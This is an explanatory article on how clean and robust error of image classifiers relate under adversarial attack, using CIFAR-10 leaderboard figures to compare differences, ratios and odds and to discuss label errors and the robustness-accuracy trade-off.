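# Robust accuracy and clean accuracy: what a rise from 1% to 30% error under adversarial attack means

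## What clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Its clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter every input, within stated limits, in whatever way does the most harm. Clean error and robust error are the corresponding shares that it labels incorrectly. For example, an image classifier may mislabel 1% of a set of photographs, and 30% of the same photographs after an attacker has shifted their colours slightly.

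Interest in the gap between clean and robust accuracy grew out of work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. They slightly changed the pixels of images that a leading recognition program had classified correctly. The program then mislabeled the changed images, though people typically could not tell them from the originals. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) recounts that result but defines an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. This definition does not require the change to be small or the attacker to start from an ordinary image. The threat model sets such limits by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and may do, so robust accuracy is undefined until a threat model is chosen.

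### CIFAR-10 and the permitted changes

The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs collected by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Developers train on 50,000 images and test on the other 10,000, which include 1,000 from each class. Each test image therefore accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Random guessing would get about 10% right.

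The classifier receives each CIFAR-10 image as 3,072 numbers, because each of the 32 × 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, the attacker may add or subtract up to 8 from each value, so a green value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so they write this limit as 8/255. The limit is called the perturbation budget, or ε, and it applies to the ℓ∞ norm of the attacker's change, which is the largest change to any single value. Even if the attacker changes all 3,072 values by the full amount, the ℓ∞ norm is still only 8/255.

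If each value can change only in whole steps, it has up to 17 settings, so the attacker can choose from up to 17^3,072 permitted versions of a single photograph, a number with 3,780 digits.

The threat model also assumes that the attacker wants any wrong label, not a particular one, and knows everything about the model, including its internal weights. Researchers call this condition white-box. The attacker can change the test images but can't choose which images to start from. Gilmer and colleagues inferred much the same rules, a sampled starting image and a budget measured by a norm, from well over fifty papers on defences.

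Robust accuracy assumes that an image's true label stays the same under every permitted change. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, explains that the field chose its budgets so that this should hold. For example, a picture of a horse with every value shifted by up to 8 steps should still show a horse. If that holds, any answer other than "horse" is a mistake, and the tester can keep using the original label without having anyone check the altered picture.

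### The two formulas

Write x for an image, y for its correct label and f(x) for the class that the model outputs. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and E stands for the average over images and their labels. Then

clean error = E( 1[f(x) ≠ y] )

On a test set this comes down to counting: give each misclassified image a 1, every other image a 0, and take the mean. For robust error, let δ stand for a change to the image, again a list of 3,072 numbers:

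robust error = E( max over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y] )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For one image and one permitted change, the innermost expression is 1 if the model mislabels the altered image. The maximum over all permitted changes to that image is 1 if any of them causes an error, and 0 otherwise. An image that fails under only one of the 17 to the power 3,072 changes therefore counts as much as an image that fails under nearly all of them. The average then gives each image the same weight.

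Robust error takes the worst case over changes to each input, then averages over inputs. Gilmer and colleagues describe it as the probability that a random sample lies within ε of some input that the model misclassifies. They stress that this expectation over the data gives no worst-case guarantee. A model with 70% robust accuracy could still fail on every picture of some kind, provided that such pictures are rare enough in the test set.

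Robust error takes the maximum over changes inside the average over images, so the attacker can choose a different change for each image. Suppose a test set has two images, and the model misclassifies the first only under change a and the second only under change b. The robust error is then 100%. If the attacker had to apply the same change to both images, the error would be only 50%. In general, moving the maximum outside the average can lower the error but never raise it.

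### Why robust error cannot be the smaller number

The attacker may leave an image unchanged, so any image the model already mislabels also counts as a robust error. Robust error is therefore at least as large as clean error for any model and any budget ε. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) state this inequality in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* and add that the two errors are equal when ε = 0. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so robust error never falls as ε grows.

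What lies between the two errors has a name of its own. Zhang and colleagues define boundary error as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where its output switches from one class to another. They set this out for two classes. With ten, the same idea covers the images that the model labels correctly when unaltered and wrongly under some permitted change. An image that counts towards robust error is either wrong from the start or wrong only after a change. It cannot be both, so the shares add up:

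robust error = clean error + boundary error

Suppose a model mislabels 100 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images when they are unaltered, and 3,000 under attack. The 3,000 necessarily include the 100. The model labels the other 2,900 correctly until an attacker alters them, and it labels the remaining 7,000 images correctly under every permitted change. Its robust error of 30% is the sum of a 1% clean error and a 29% boundary error, so nearly all of it comes from images that the model labels correctly in ordinary use.

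A classifier can have a small boundary error and still be inaccurate. A program that labels every image "cat" gets 1,000 of the 10,000 images right, and changing pixels never changes its answer. Its boundary error is therefore zero, and its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%.

Zhang and colleagues construct a case at the opposite extreme. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that learns the strips perfectly has zero clean error. But from every point, a move of at most ε reaches a neighbouring strip, where the classifier correctly outputs the other label. Its robust error is therefore 100%, all of it boundary error, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of only 50%. The example is artificial, and it breaks the assumption about labels, since the true label changes along with the classifier's output.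 But it shows that the formula compares the model's output with y, the label of the starting point, wherever the attacker moves the input.

### From the definition to a measured score

Nobody can check 17 to the power 3,072 versions of a photograph one by one. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Testers therefore run attacks, which are programs that search for a harmful change. A successful attack proves that the image belongs in the robust error, but a failed one is inconclusive because a better attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and measured boundary error is a lower bound on the true one.

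Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, to make results comparable. It tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at the same budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. If another attack has lowered an entry's score further, the leaderboard records the lower figure as the "best known" robust accuracy and ranks by that. It also lists a standard model, trained without any defence, which labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly but 0.0% under attack, because for practically every image it gets right, there is a permitted change that makes it wrong.

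The leading entries owe their scores to adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images while the model is still learning. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The training program first makes a small random change to each image. It then works out which direction to move each pixel value to increase the model's loss, a smooth measure of how wrong the output is, and moves the value 2/255 that way. Any value more than 8/255 from the original is pulled back to that limit. After ten such steps, the program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, then attacks the next batch using the new weights. In effect, this minimises the formula for robust error, with the loss replacing the count of mistakes because a count has no slope for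 the program to follow. The ten extra steps mean that each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10.

### The scores on CIFAR-10

The running example comes from figures that Bartoldson and colleagues gave in 2024, when they put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100% and the best robust accuracy at just over 70%. Their own model then set a new best for robust accuracy, and it still ranks first on RobustBench, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

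*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of defended and undefended classifiers, gives a higher figure of 75.28% for MeanSparse, which it lists as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. MeanSparse is the Bartoldson model with an extra operation inserted after training, and 75.28% is its accuracy under AutoAttack. A further attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. The lower figure is the better estimate because each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

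Recent gains in robust accuracy are often fractions of a point. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports 93.17% clean accuracy and 67.86% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network much smaller than the leader's. With the earlier training recipe, the same network reached 67.31% under AutoAttack.

The identity for boundary error converts the leaderboard's accuracies into the same three quantities as in the running example. The table also includes two older models, published by Madry and colleagues in 2018 and Zhang and colleagues in 2019, to show how much the scores have changed.

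| Model | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no defence | 5.22% | 94.78% | 100.0% |
| Madry and colleagues | 12.86% | 43.10% | 55.96% |
| Zhang and colleagues (budget of 0.031, just under 8/255) | 15.08% | 31.84% | 46.92% |
| MeanSparse | 6.40% | 20.50% | 26.90% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 6.32% | 19.97% | 26.29% |
| Running example | 1% | 29% | 30% |

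No model on the leaderboard resembles the last row. The best clean score, which Bunzel gives as 99.50%, comes from a model without adversarial training, while the model with the highest robust accuracy misclassifies more than 6% of unaltered images. The pair of 1% and 30% is an illustration with round numbers, and it would overstate the performance of a single existing CIFAR-10 classifier.

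## Differences, ratios and odds: ways to state the gap

The error rates in the running example, 1% and 30%, support at least five correct statements about the size of the attack's effect, with figures ranging from 29 percentage points to a factor of 42. In a test of 10,000 images, all five come from the same two counts, 100 clean errors and 3,000 robust errors.

The simplest way to state the gap is as a difference, called the boundary error. Here it is 29 percentage points, meaning that an attacker can make the model fail on 29 more images out of every 100. The difference is also the figure to use when attackers reach only some of the inputs. If they reach a share q, and those inputs are otherwise like the rest, the model's overall error is 1% + q × 29 percentage points. If they reach a tenth of the inputs, the overall error is 3.9%.

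Dividing the error rates instead of subtracting them gives a ratio of 30, so the model makes 30 errors under attack for each one it makes in ordinary use. The reciprocal means that one in 30 of the errors under attack would have happened without an attacker.

Accuracy falls from 99% to 70%, a loss of 29/99, or 29.3%, of its original value. The attack success rate is also 29.3% if the tester counts only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, since the attack works on 2,900 of those 9,900. The two figures agree because images that the model already mislabeled count as errors both before and after the attack.

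Odds compare errors with correct answers. The model makes one error for every 99 correct answers on unaltered images and three for every seven under attack, so the odds of an error grow by a factor of (3/7) ÷ (1/99), or about 42. Counting correct answers instead of errors inverts this odds ratio to 1/42, while the plain ratio changes from 30 for errors to 0.71 for accuracy. The odds ratio is easy to misread as meaning that the model is 42 times as likely to err under attack, when it is 30 times as likely. The two ratios are close only when both error rates are small. For a rise from 0.1% to 3%, the plain ratio is 30 and the odds ratio is 30.9.

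### Which images an attack success rate counts

Researchers compute the attack success rate in different ways. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that papers often, but not always, require the model to classify the original image correctly. Some papers count any altered image that the model labels differently from the original. In the running example, that rule gives between 29% and 30% of all images, depending on how many of the 100 clean errors the attacker can change to another label, including the correct one.

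Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, divide the number of misclassified attacked images by the number of all test images, which gives 30% in the running example. They call this "adversarial accuracy", although by their formula it is an error rate. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, a comparison of network designs, report robustness as one minus the attack success rate. That gives 70.7% if the rate covers only images the model classified correctly before the attack, and 70% if it covers all images. The two versions differ little here because clean error is only 1%, but the gap grows with clean error.

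When a tester runs several attacks, the success rate also depends on how the results are combined. Suppose one attack defeats 2,000 of the 9,900 correctly classified images and another defeats 1,500, including 600 that the first also defeats. The better attack alone has a success rate of 20.2%. Together they defeat 2,900 images, or 29.3%. Carlini and colleagues recommend the combined figure, which counts an image as lost if any of the attacks defeats it, in line with the definition of robust error. When an attacker can keep trying against a live system, a report should also state the number of attempts behind the success rate.

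### A better model with a larger gap

Suppose model A is the running example and model B has a clean error of 10% and a robust error of 35%. A makes fewer errors than B in both conditions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 1% | 10% |
| Robust error | 30% | 35% |
| Increase in error | 29 points | 25 points |
| Ratio of robust to clean error | 30 | 3.5 |
| Share of accuracy lost, or attack success on images first classified correctly | 29.3% | 27.8% |
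| Odds ratio | 42.4 | 4.8 |

B does better than A on every measure of change. The ranking can also depend on how attack success is defined. One minus the success rate is 70.7% for A and 72.2% for B when the rate is calculated only over images that were classified correctly before the attack, but 70% and 65% over all images.

Model A is the better choice however common attacks are. If attackers target a share q of the inputs, A's overall error is 9 − 4q points lower than B's, which is nine points when no inputs are attacked and five when all are. B has the smaller gap between clean and robust error only because it mislabels 900 more of the unaltered images, which leaves fewer correct predictions for an attacker to change.

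The gap still measures how much the attacker gains. Attacking every image adds 2,900 errors per 10,000 images in model A and 2,500 in model B. An attacker who pays for each attack therefore gets slightly more errors for the money against A, even though A remains more accurate under attack.

### The case for ratios and the case against

The argument for using the ratio is that errors cause harm. Suppose an operator processes 10,000 images a day and pays staff to correct every misclassified one. They correct 100 a day in ordinary use and 3,000 if every image is attacked, so the operator needs 30 times as many people. Describing the same change as a fall in accuracy from 99% to 70% makes it sound much milder. Ratios also make differences between highly accurate models easier to see. Accuracies of 99.9% and 99% are less than a percentage point apart, but the second model makes ten times as many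 errors.

This argument assumes that all errors are equally costly. Carlini and colleagues point out that an error on an input chosen by an attacker can differ in impact from an error on a random input. If each error under attack costs the operator five times as much as an error on a random input, a 30-fold rise in errors is a 150-fold rise in cost, so the ratio of error rates is the wrong number even for the purpose it suits best.

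A more serious objection is that the ratio can rise when a model improves. If model A's clean error falls from 1% to 0.5% and its robust error stays at 30%, the ratio doubles to 60. The highest possible ratio also depends on a model's clean error, because robust error cannot exceed 100%. With its original clean error of 1%, A could reach a ratio of 100, while B, with a clean error of 10%, cannot exceed 10.

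On CIFAR-10, the ratio of robust error to clean error can make a weaker model look sturdier. The standard model on RobustBench goes from 5.22% error to 100% under attack, a ratio of 19. That is lower than the running example's ratio of 30, even though the standard model fails on every attacked image. Among the defended models, the one Zhang and colleagues published in 2019 has a ratio of 3.1, while the current leader, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a ratio of 4.2. Yet the leader has less than half the clean error and little more than half the robust error.

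A developer can improve all the measures of change by making the model worse. Suppose the developer changes model A so that it always misclassifies 900 of the 2,900 images it previously got wrong only under attack. Clean error rises to 10% and robust error stays at 30%. The difference shrinks from 29 points to 20, the ratio from 30 to 3, the odds ratio from 42 to 3.9, and the attack's success rate on correctly classified images from 29.3% to 22.2%. Yet the new model is no better than A on any image, attacked or not. A ratio can help an operator plan for one model already in use, but it is a poor way to rank models.

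### Few clean errors make an uncertain ratio

A ratio with a small denominator is also hard to measure. We can work out the sampling error because every clean error is also a robust error. Let C be the number of clean errors and R the number of robust errors. For a given R, C behaves like the number of heads in R tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the clean error rate divided by the robust error rate. In the running example, p is 1/30. Estimating the ratio therefore means estimating a single proportion, C/R, and taking its reciprocal.

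The variance of such a proportion is p(1 − p)/R. For its logarithm, the usual approximation divides this by p². With C/R standing in for p, the result simplifies to

variance of ln(R/C) ≈ 1/C − 1/R

With 10,000 images, C is 100 and R is 3,000, so the variance is 0.0097 and the standard error is 0.098. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way on the logarithmic scale, which means dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.21. The interval runs from about 25 to 36. With 1,000 images and the same error rates, C is 10 and R is 300. The factor grows to 1.84, and the interval runs from about 16 to 55. This second interval is rough because the approximation is weak with only ten clean errors.

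Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the clean errors. The difference is much steadier because it depends on one larger count, the 2,900 images that the model gets wrong only under attack. Its 95% interval is 28.1 to 29.9 points with 10,000 images and 26.2 to 31.8 with 1,000. Model B, with 1,000 clean errors in 10,000, has a ratio between about 3.3 and 3.7. The nesting matters more for B, where treating the two error rates as independent would overstate the standard error of the ratio's logarithm by 23%.

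In a test of 100 images, a model with a true clean error of 1% makes no clean errors about 37% of the time, which leaves the ratio undefined. All these intervals cover only the variation from drawing a different random set of images, not the effect of a stronger attack.

### Wrong labels in the test set

When clean error is near 1%, it is hard to tell a model's mistakes from wrong labels in the test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such labels in ten widely used datasets. They first used a classifier's predicted probabilities to flag doubtful labels, including those of 275 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Five paid online workers then examined each flagged image, and the researchers counted the label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

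They confirmed 54 errors this way, or 0.54% of the test set. For 18 of the 54, a majority of the workers chose the class that the classifier had suggested. For 32, no answer got a majority, and for the other four, a majority saw neither of the two classes offered. The total is a lower bound because nobody checked the 9,725 images that the classifier had not flagged.

A later count is somewhat higher. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used about 50 human votes for each CIFAR-10 test image and called a label wrong if the most common vote was for another class. This was true of 0.8% of the labels, or about 80 images. The best classifier in Guo's tests also had an error of 0.8%. The most common vote can be wrong for such small pictures, but based on the two counts together, the share of doubtful labels is about the same as the clean error in the running example.

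Wrong labels affect the ratio far more than the difference. In Guo's tests, 19 classifiers disagreed with the test label on a median of 47% of the mislabelled images. Because the classifiers varied in accuracy, that share is only a rough guide for model A, but if it held, about 38 of the model's 100 clean errors would come from wrong labels. Dropping the 80 mislabelled images would then leave 62 clean errors among 9,920 images. Between 2,920 and 2,962 robust errors would remain, depending on how many of the dropped images had been among them. The ratio would rise from 30 to about 47, while the difference would stay close to 29 points.

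A very low clean error can suggest that a model has learned the labellers' mistakes. The best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 99.50%, leaves 50 errors. If 80 labels are wrong, a model with that accuracy must match at least 30 of them. Northcutt and colleagues found evidence of this on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they corrected or removed the wrong labels, the overall ranking of 34 models hardly changed. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that best matched the original labels fell to 29th place once the labels were corrected. They saw the same pattern among 13 CIFAR-10 models.

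Label errors are more common on ImageNet itself. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated its validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A perfect classifier would therefore have an error of at least 12% by those labels. Because robust error cannot exceed 100%, its ratio of robust to clean error could be at most about 8.

### How research on image corruption corrected for clean accuracy

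Researchers who study ordinary damage to images, such as noise, blur and fog, met the problem of models A and B with real classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. No attacker picks the damage, so this is a test of average performance. Their first score, the corruption error, divides a model's total error over the five severities by that of AlexNet, an early network that serves as the baseline. They then proposed a second score that counts only the increase over clean error:

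relative corruption error = Σ (E_s − E_clean) / Σ (A_s − A_clean)

E_s is the model's error at severity s, A_s is AlexNet's, and both sums run over the five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula without the inner brackets, so it is unclear how many times to subtract the clean error. *DFM-X* (2023), a later paper on training image classifiers, includes the brackets.

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks on images with Gaussian noise, the grainy kind that appears in low light. AlexNet has an error of 43.5% on clean images and an average of 88.6% on noisy ones. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, has errors of 23.9% and about 70.9%. Its error on noisy images is 80% of AlexNet's, so its corruption error is 80%. But its error rises by 47.0 points from clean to noisy images, compared with 45.1 for AlexNet, so its relative corruption error is 104%. Averaged over all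 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's corruption error is 76.7% and its relative corruption error is 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the networks from AlexNet to ResNet had become more accurate without becoming more robust to corruption in itself.

That conclusion depends on measuring the decline in points. AlexNet starts with an accuracy of 56.5%, so it has less accuracy to lose. Noise removes 80% of its accuracy and 62% of ResNet-50's, which makes ResNet-50 clearly more robust by that measure. The two measures also disagree in the running example. With model B as the baseline instead of AlexNet, the model whose error rises from 1% to 30% scores 86% on the first measure (30/35) and 116% on the second (29/25). The relative score is more persuasive when it agrees with the raw errors. DenseNet-121 has a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50, at 25.6%, but does better on both corruption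 scores, with 73.4% and 92.8%, so its advantage on corrupted images cannot come from better clean accuracy.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, took another approach. They compared each model with what its clean accuracy would lead one to expect. Write acc₁ for accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ for accuracy on a harder one, such as a fresh collection of photographs. Then

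effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the harder set that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy usually reach. Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 standard ImageNet models. They converted the accuracies to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer and fitted a straight line. On one of the new test sets the models lay almost exactly on it.

Taori and colleagues introduce effective robustness with two models much like A and B. On a harder test set, one falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and the other from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust, even though it ends up one point lower. Suppose standard models with 80% accuracy usually reach 70% on the harder set, and those with 90% usually reach 80%. The first model's effective robustness is then +5 points and the second's is −4.

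The same paper warns against using effective robustness alone, since a change to a model could raise it while lowering both accuracies. It therefore adds a second score, relative robustness, which is the changed model's accuracy on the harder set minus the original model's. The two scores had opposite signs in a test on video, where the harder task counted the worst prediction among neighbouring frames. Models built to resist small attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, so on average they did better than their clean accuracy predicted. But the average relative robustness, for models of the ResNet-50 type, was −8.5 points, so on average those models did worse than the ordinary models they replaced.

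Effective robustness adds little to robust accuracy in the standard CIFAR-10 attack test. If undefended models all do as badly under attack as the standard model on RobustBench, β is zero at every level of clean accuracy, and effective robustness equals robust accuracy. Model A then scores 70% and model B 65%, which correctly ranks A higher.

Wrong labels can also distort effective robustness. Guo tested 22 models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures chosen because an earlier classifier had failed on them, and found that correcting the labels raised the models' effective robustness from −3.7 to +2.1 points. AI judges supplied some of those corrections. On the half of the set that people had relabelled, effective robustness stayed negative, rising from −12.5 to −8.4 points.

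### Which numbers to report

A test report should always give both raw error rates and the number of images. Carlini and colleagues ask for clean accuracy alongside accuracy under attack because a defence that greatly reduces clean accuracy may be useless in practice. Readers can calculate the other measures from the two rates, but they can't recover the rates from a single measure. A gap of 29 points could be a rise from 1% to 30% or from 50% to 79%, and "thirty times the error" could be a rise from 0.1% to 3% or from 3% to 90%.

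Both rates should come from the same images. Attacks take time, so a tester might measure clean error on all 10,000 images and robust error on only 1,000 of them. The clean errors are then not a subset of the robust errors, so neither the subtraction nor the interval for the ratio is exact. Reporting counts, such as 100 clean errors and 3,000 robust errors among the same 10,000 images, avoids the ambiguity.

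## The clean accuracy that robust models give up

The two error rates should also come from the same model, but 1% is close to the lowest clean error and 30% is close to the lowest robust error, which two different models achieved. In VanillaBench, which Bunzel published in July 2026, the best standard model has a clean error of 0.5% and probably fails on nearly every attacked image. MeanSparse has a clean error of 6.4% and a robust error of 24.7% under AutoAttack.

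Replacing the first model with the second therefore adds about 590 errors per 10,000 unaltered images, but prevents about 7,500 errors per 10,000 images if attackers alter every one. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how serious each error is.

### The loss across 186 models

Papers on new defences usually report the clean and robust accuracy of the defended model but not the accuracy of a comparable standard model, so readers can't see how much clean accuracy the defence gives up. Bunzel calculated this loss for all 186 defended models on RobustBench by comparing each one's clean accuracy with that of several standard models. RobustBench divides its entries into four tracks. Three limit the ℓ∞ norm of the attacker's change, and the fourth limits its ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, to 0.5. One track uses CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with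 100 classes.

Bunzel took the first reference accuracies from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. They are the best standard accuracy on each dataset, the median, and the median of the ten best, calculated with and without models that used extra training data. Another reference is the best standard model published up to the defended model's year. The last is a standard model with the same architecture (network design) as the defended model.

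The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The last column includes only the defended models for which Bunzel found a published standard accuracy of exactly the same architecture.

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Best standard model | Loss against best | Loss against median | Loss against matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
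| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 99.50% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 99.50% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 96.08% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 91.00% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best standard model overstates how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because that model usually also has a better architecture. In the first row, the loss shrinks from 12.0 to 7.6 points when the architectures match, so more than a third of it has little to do with the defence. Matching the year of publication makes almost no difference, because the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 has been 99.50% since 2020.

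Some of the clean accuracy that robust models lose on ImageNet may not be real accuracy. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the labels to be wrong. If that is right, the best standard model, which agrees with 91% of the labels, must match some of the wrong ones, and a defended model that doesn't match them scores lower as a result.

The loss in clean accuracy also varies widely around these averages. One CIFAR-10 model scores 54.77 points below the best standard model, so it mislabels more than half of the unaltered images. The ten most robust models in the same track lose only 5.85 points on average, but their counterparts on ImageNet lose 13.06 and those on CIFAR-100 lose 21.21. The best result is a defended model that beats its matched standard model by 0.40 points under the ℓ2 budget.

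Bunzel found a match for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these matches are approximate, using a related architecture instead of the same one. All 94 are in the CIFAR tracks, where they make up about three-fifths of the matches. For WideResNet-70-16, a very large network behind many of the strongest entries, Bunzel used the 95.34% accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. A standard WideResNet-70-16 might well do better, in which case the table understates the loss. On CIFAR-100, the approximate matches seem to overstate the loss, since the average loss is 3.5 points smaller without them, although only ten models there have exact matches.

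Bunzel also took the standard accuracies from published papers and model collections, without retesting the models under one procedure. Some figure captions contradict the tables. According to one caption, no defended CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the average in the tables is 87.49%. Another gives the standard reference for ImageNet as 93.58%, above the best accuracy in the tables. The tables agree with the text and with each other on these points, so they are the better source.

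### A task on which the loss is unavoidable

VanillaBench measures what existing defended models lose, which leaves open whether a better training method could avoid the loss. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task on which no method could. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

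strong feature = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

each weak feature = an independent draw from N(ηy, 1)

Here N(ηy, 1) is the bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, and η is a small positive number. Tsipras and colleagues use p = 0.95 as their example. Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature then matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

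An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, moves each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class. This shifts the mean of their average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same attack moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

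No combination of the features achieves both results. After the attack, the weak features of a −1 input have exactly the same distribution as those of an ordinary +1 input. Consider inputs on which the strong feature points to one class and the weak features come from the distribution of the other. In ordinary data, 5% of inputs are like this, and the classifier should trust the weak features. Under attack, 95% of inputs are like this, and it should trust the strong one. The classifier cannot tell the two situations apart. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can afford to trust the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts, because trusting it in all of them would cost five points. It is then right on a fifth of 95% of the attacked inputs, which is 19%. Tsipras and colleagues prove the general bound for any attacker with a budget of at least 2η:

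robust accuracy ≤ clean error × p / (1 − p)

If the strong feature is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95), each point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore reach at most 76% robust accuracy. The running example has 1% clean error, which would limit its robust accuracy to 19%. Its 70% robust accuracy is possible only if the strong feature is right at least 98.6% of the time.

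More training data would not remove this conflict, because the conflict comes from the data distribution itself. To test whether real data behave the same way, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The standard classifier used even pixels that were weakly linked to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose link fell below a certain strength. When they trained ordinary classifiers on selected pixels, adding more weakly linked ones raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. These results are good evidence for the mechanism in a simple setting, but they don't provide a value of p for photographs, which we would need to calculate from the bound how much clean accuracy CIFAR-10 models must lose.

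### Changing the definition of robust error

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that the conflict comes from an inexact definition. The usual formula penalises a model for changing its answer even where the correct answer has changed as well. They add a reference classifier g, such as human vision, and count only the changes that leave its answer alone:

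adversarial risk = E( max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and g(x + δ) = g(x) of 1[f(x + δ) ≠ g(x)] − 1[f(x) ≠ g(x)] )

This is the boundary error with labels supplied by g and one extra condition on the attacker. If g is also the most accurate classifier possible for the task, a model that copies g has the lowest possible clean error, and its adversarial risk is zero because no permitted change can alter its answer. Minimising clean error and adversarial risk together therefore does not reduce clean accuracy.

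In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier relies on the weak features. The attacker's shift reverses that classifier's answer, so under the new definition it no longer counts as an attack. This resolves the conflict only if the reference is the most accurate classifier. If the reference were a person who noticed only the strong feature, the shift would again count as an attack. Suggala and colleagues accept that a trade-off returns when the reference is not the best possible classifier.

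They also show that the usual definition causes no conflict if the most accurate classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the attack budget of each input, which they call the margin condition. In a small test, they placed data in two squares with a gap of 2 between them and gave 30% of the points in each square the other square's label, so the lowest possible clean error was 30%. Linear classifiers trained against attacks reached that error for every budget up to 1, half the width of the gap. With larger budgets, clean error could rise above 30% if training put enough weight on robustness.

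Suggala and colleagues left open whether CIFAR-10 meets the margin condition at the usual budget. They cite a user study suggesting that it does not at ε = 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. The standard test already relies on the assumption that no permitted change alters an image's true class. If that is correct, the extra condition excludes nothing, and a classifier that always recognised the true class would be both accurate and robust. Redefining robust error would then not explain the loss in VanillaBench, and the cause would have to be in training.

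Training can produce a classifier that is accurate on clean data but not robust, even when a classifier that is perfect on both counts exists. Suggala and colleagues study data that vary along only a few of many dimensions. Many classifiers then have the same clean error, because their behaviour along the unused dimensions doesn't affect ordinary inputs. They prove that the usual training procedure, starting from random weights, will probably find a classifier with no clean errors and an adversarial risk of at least 95%.

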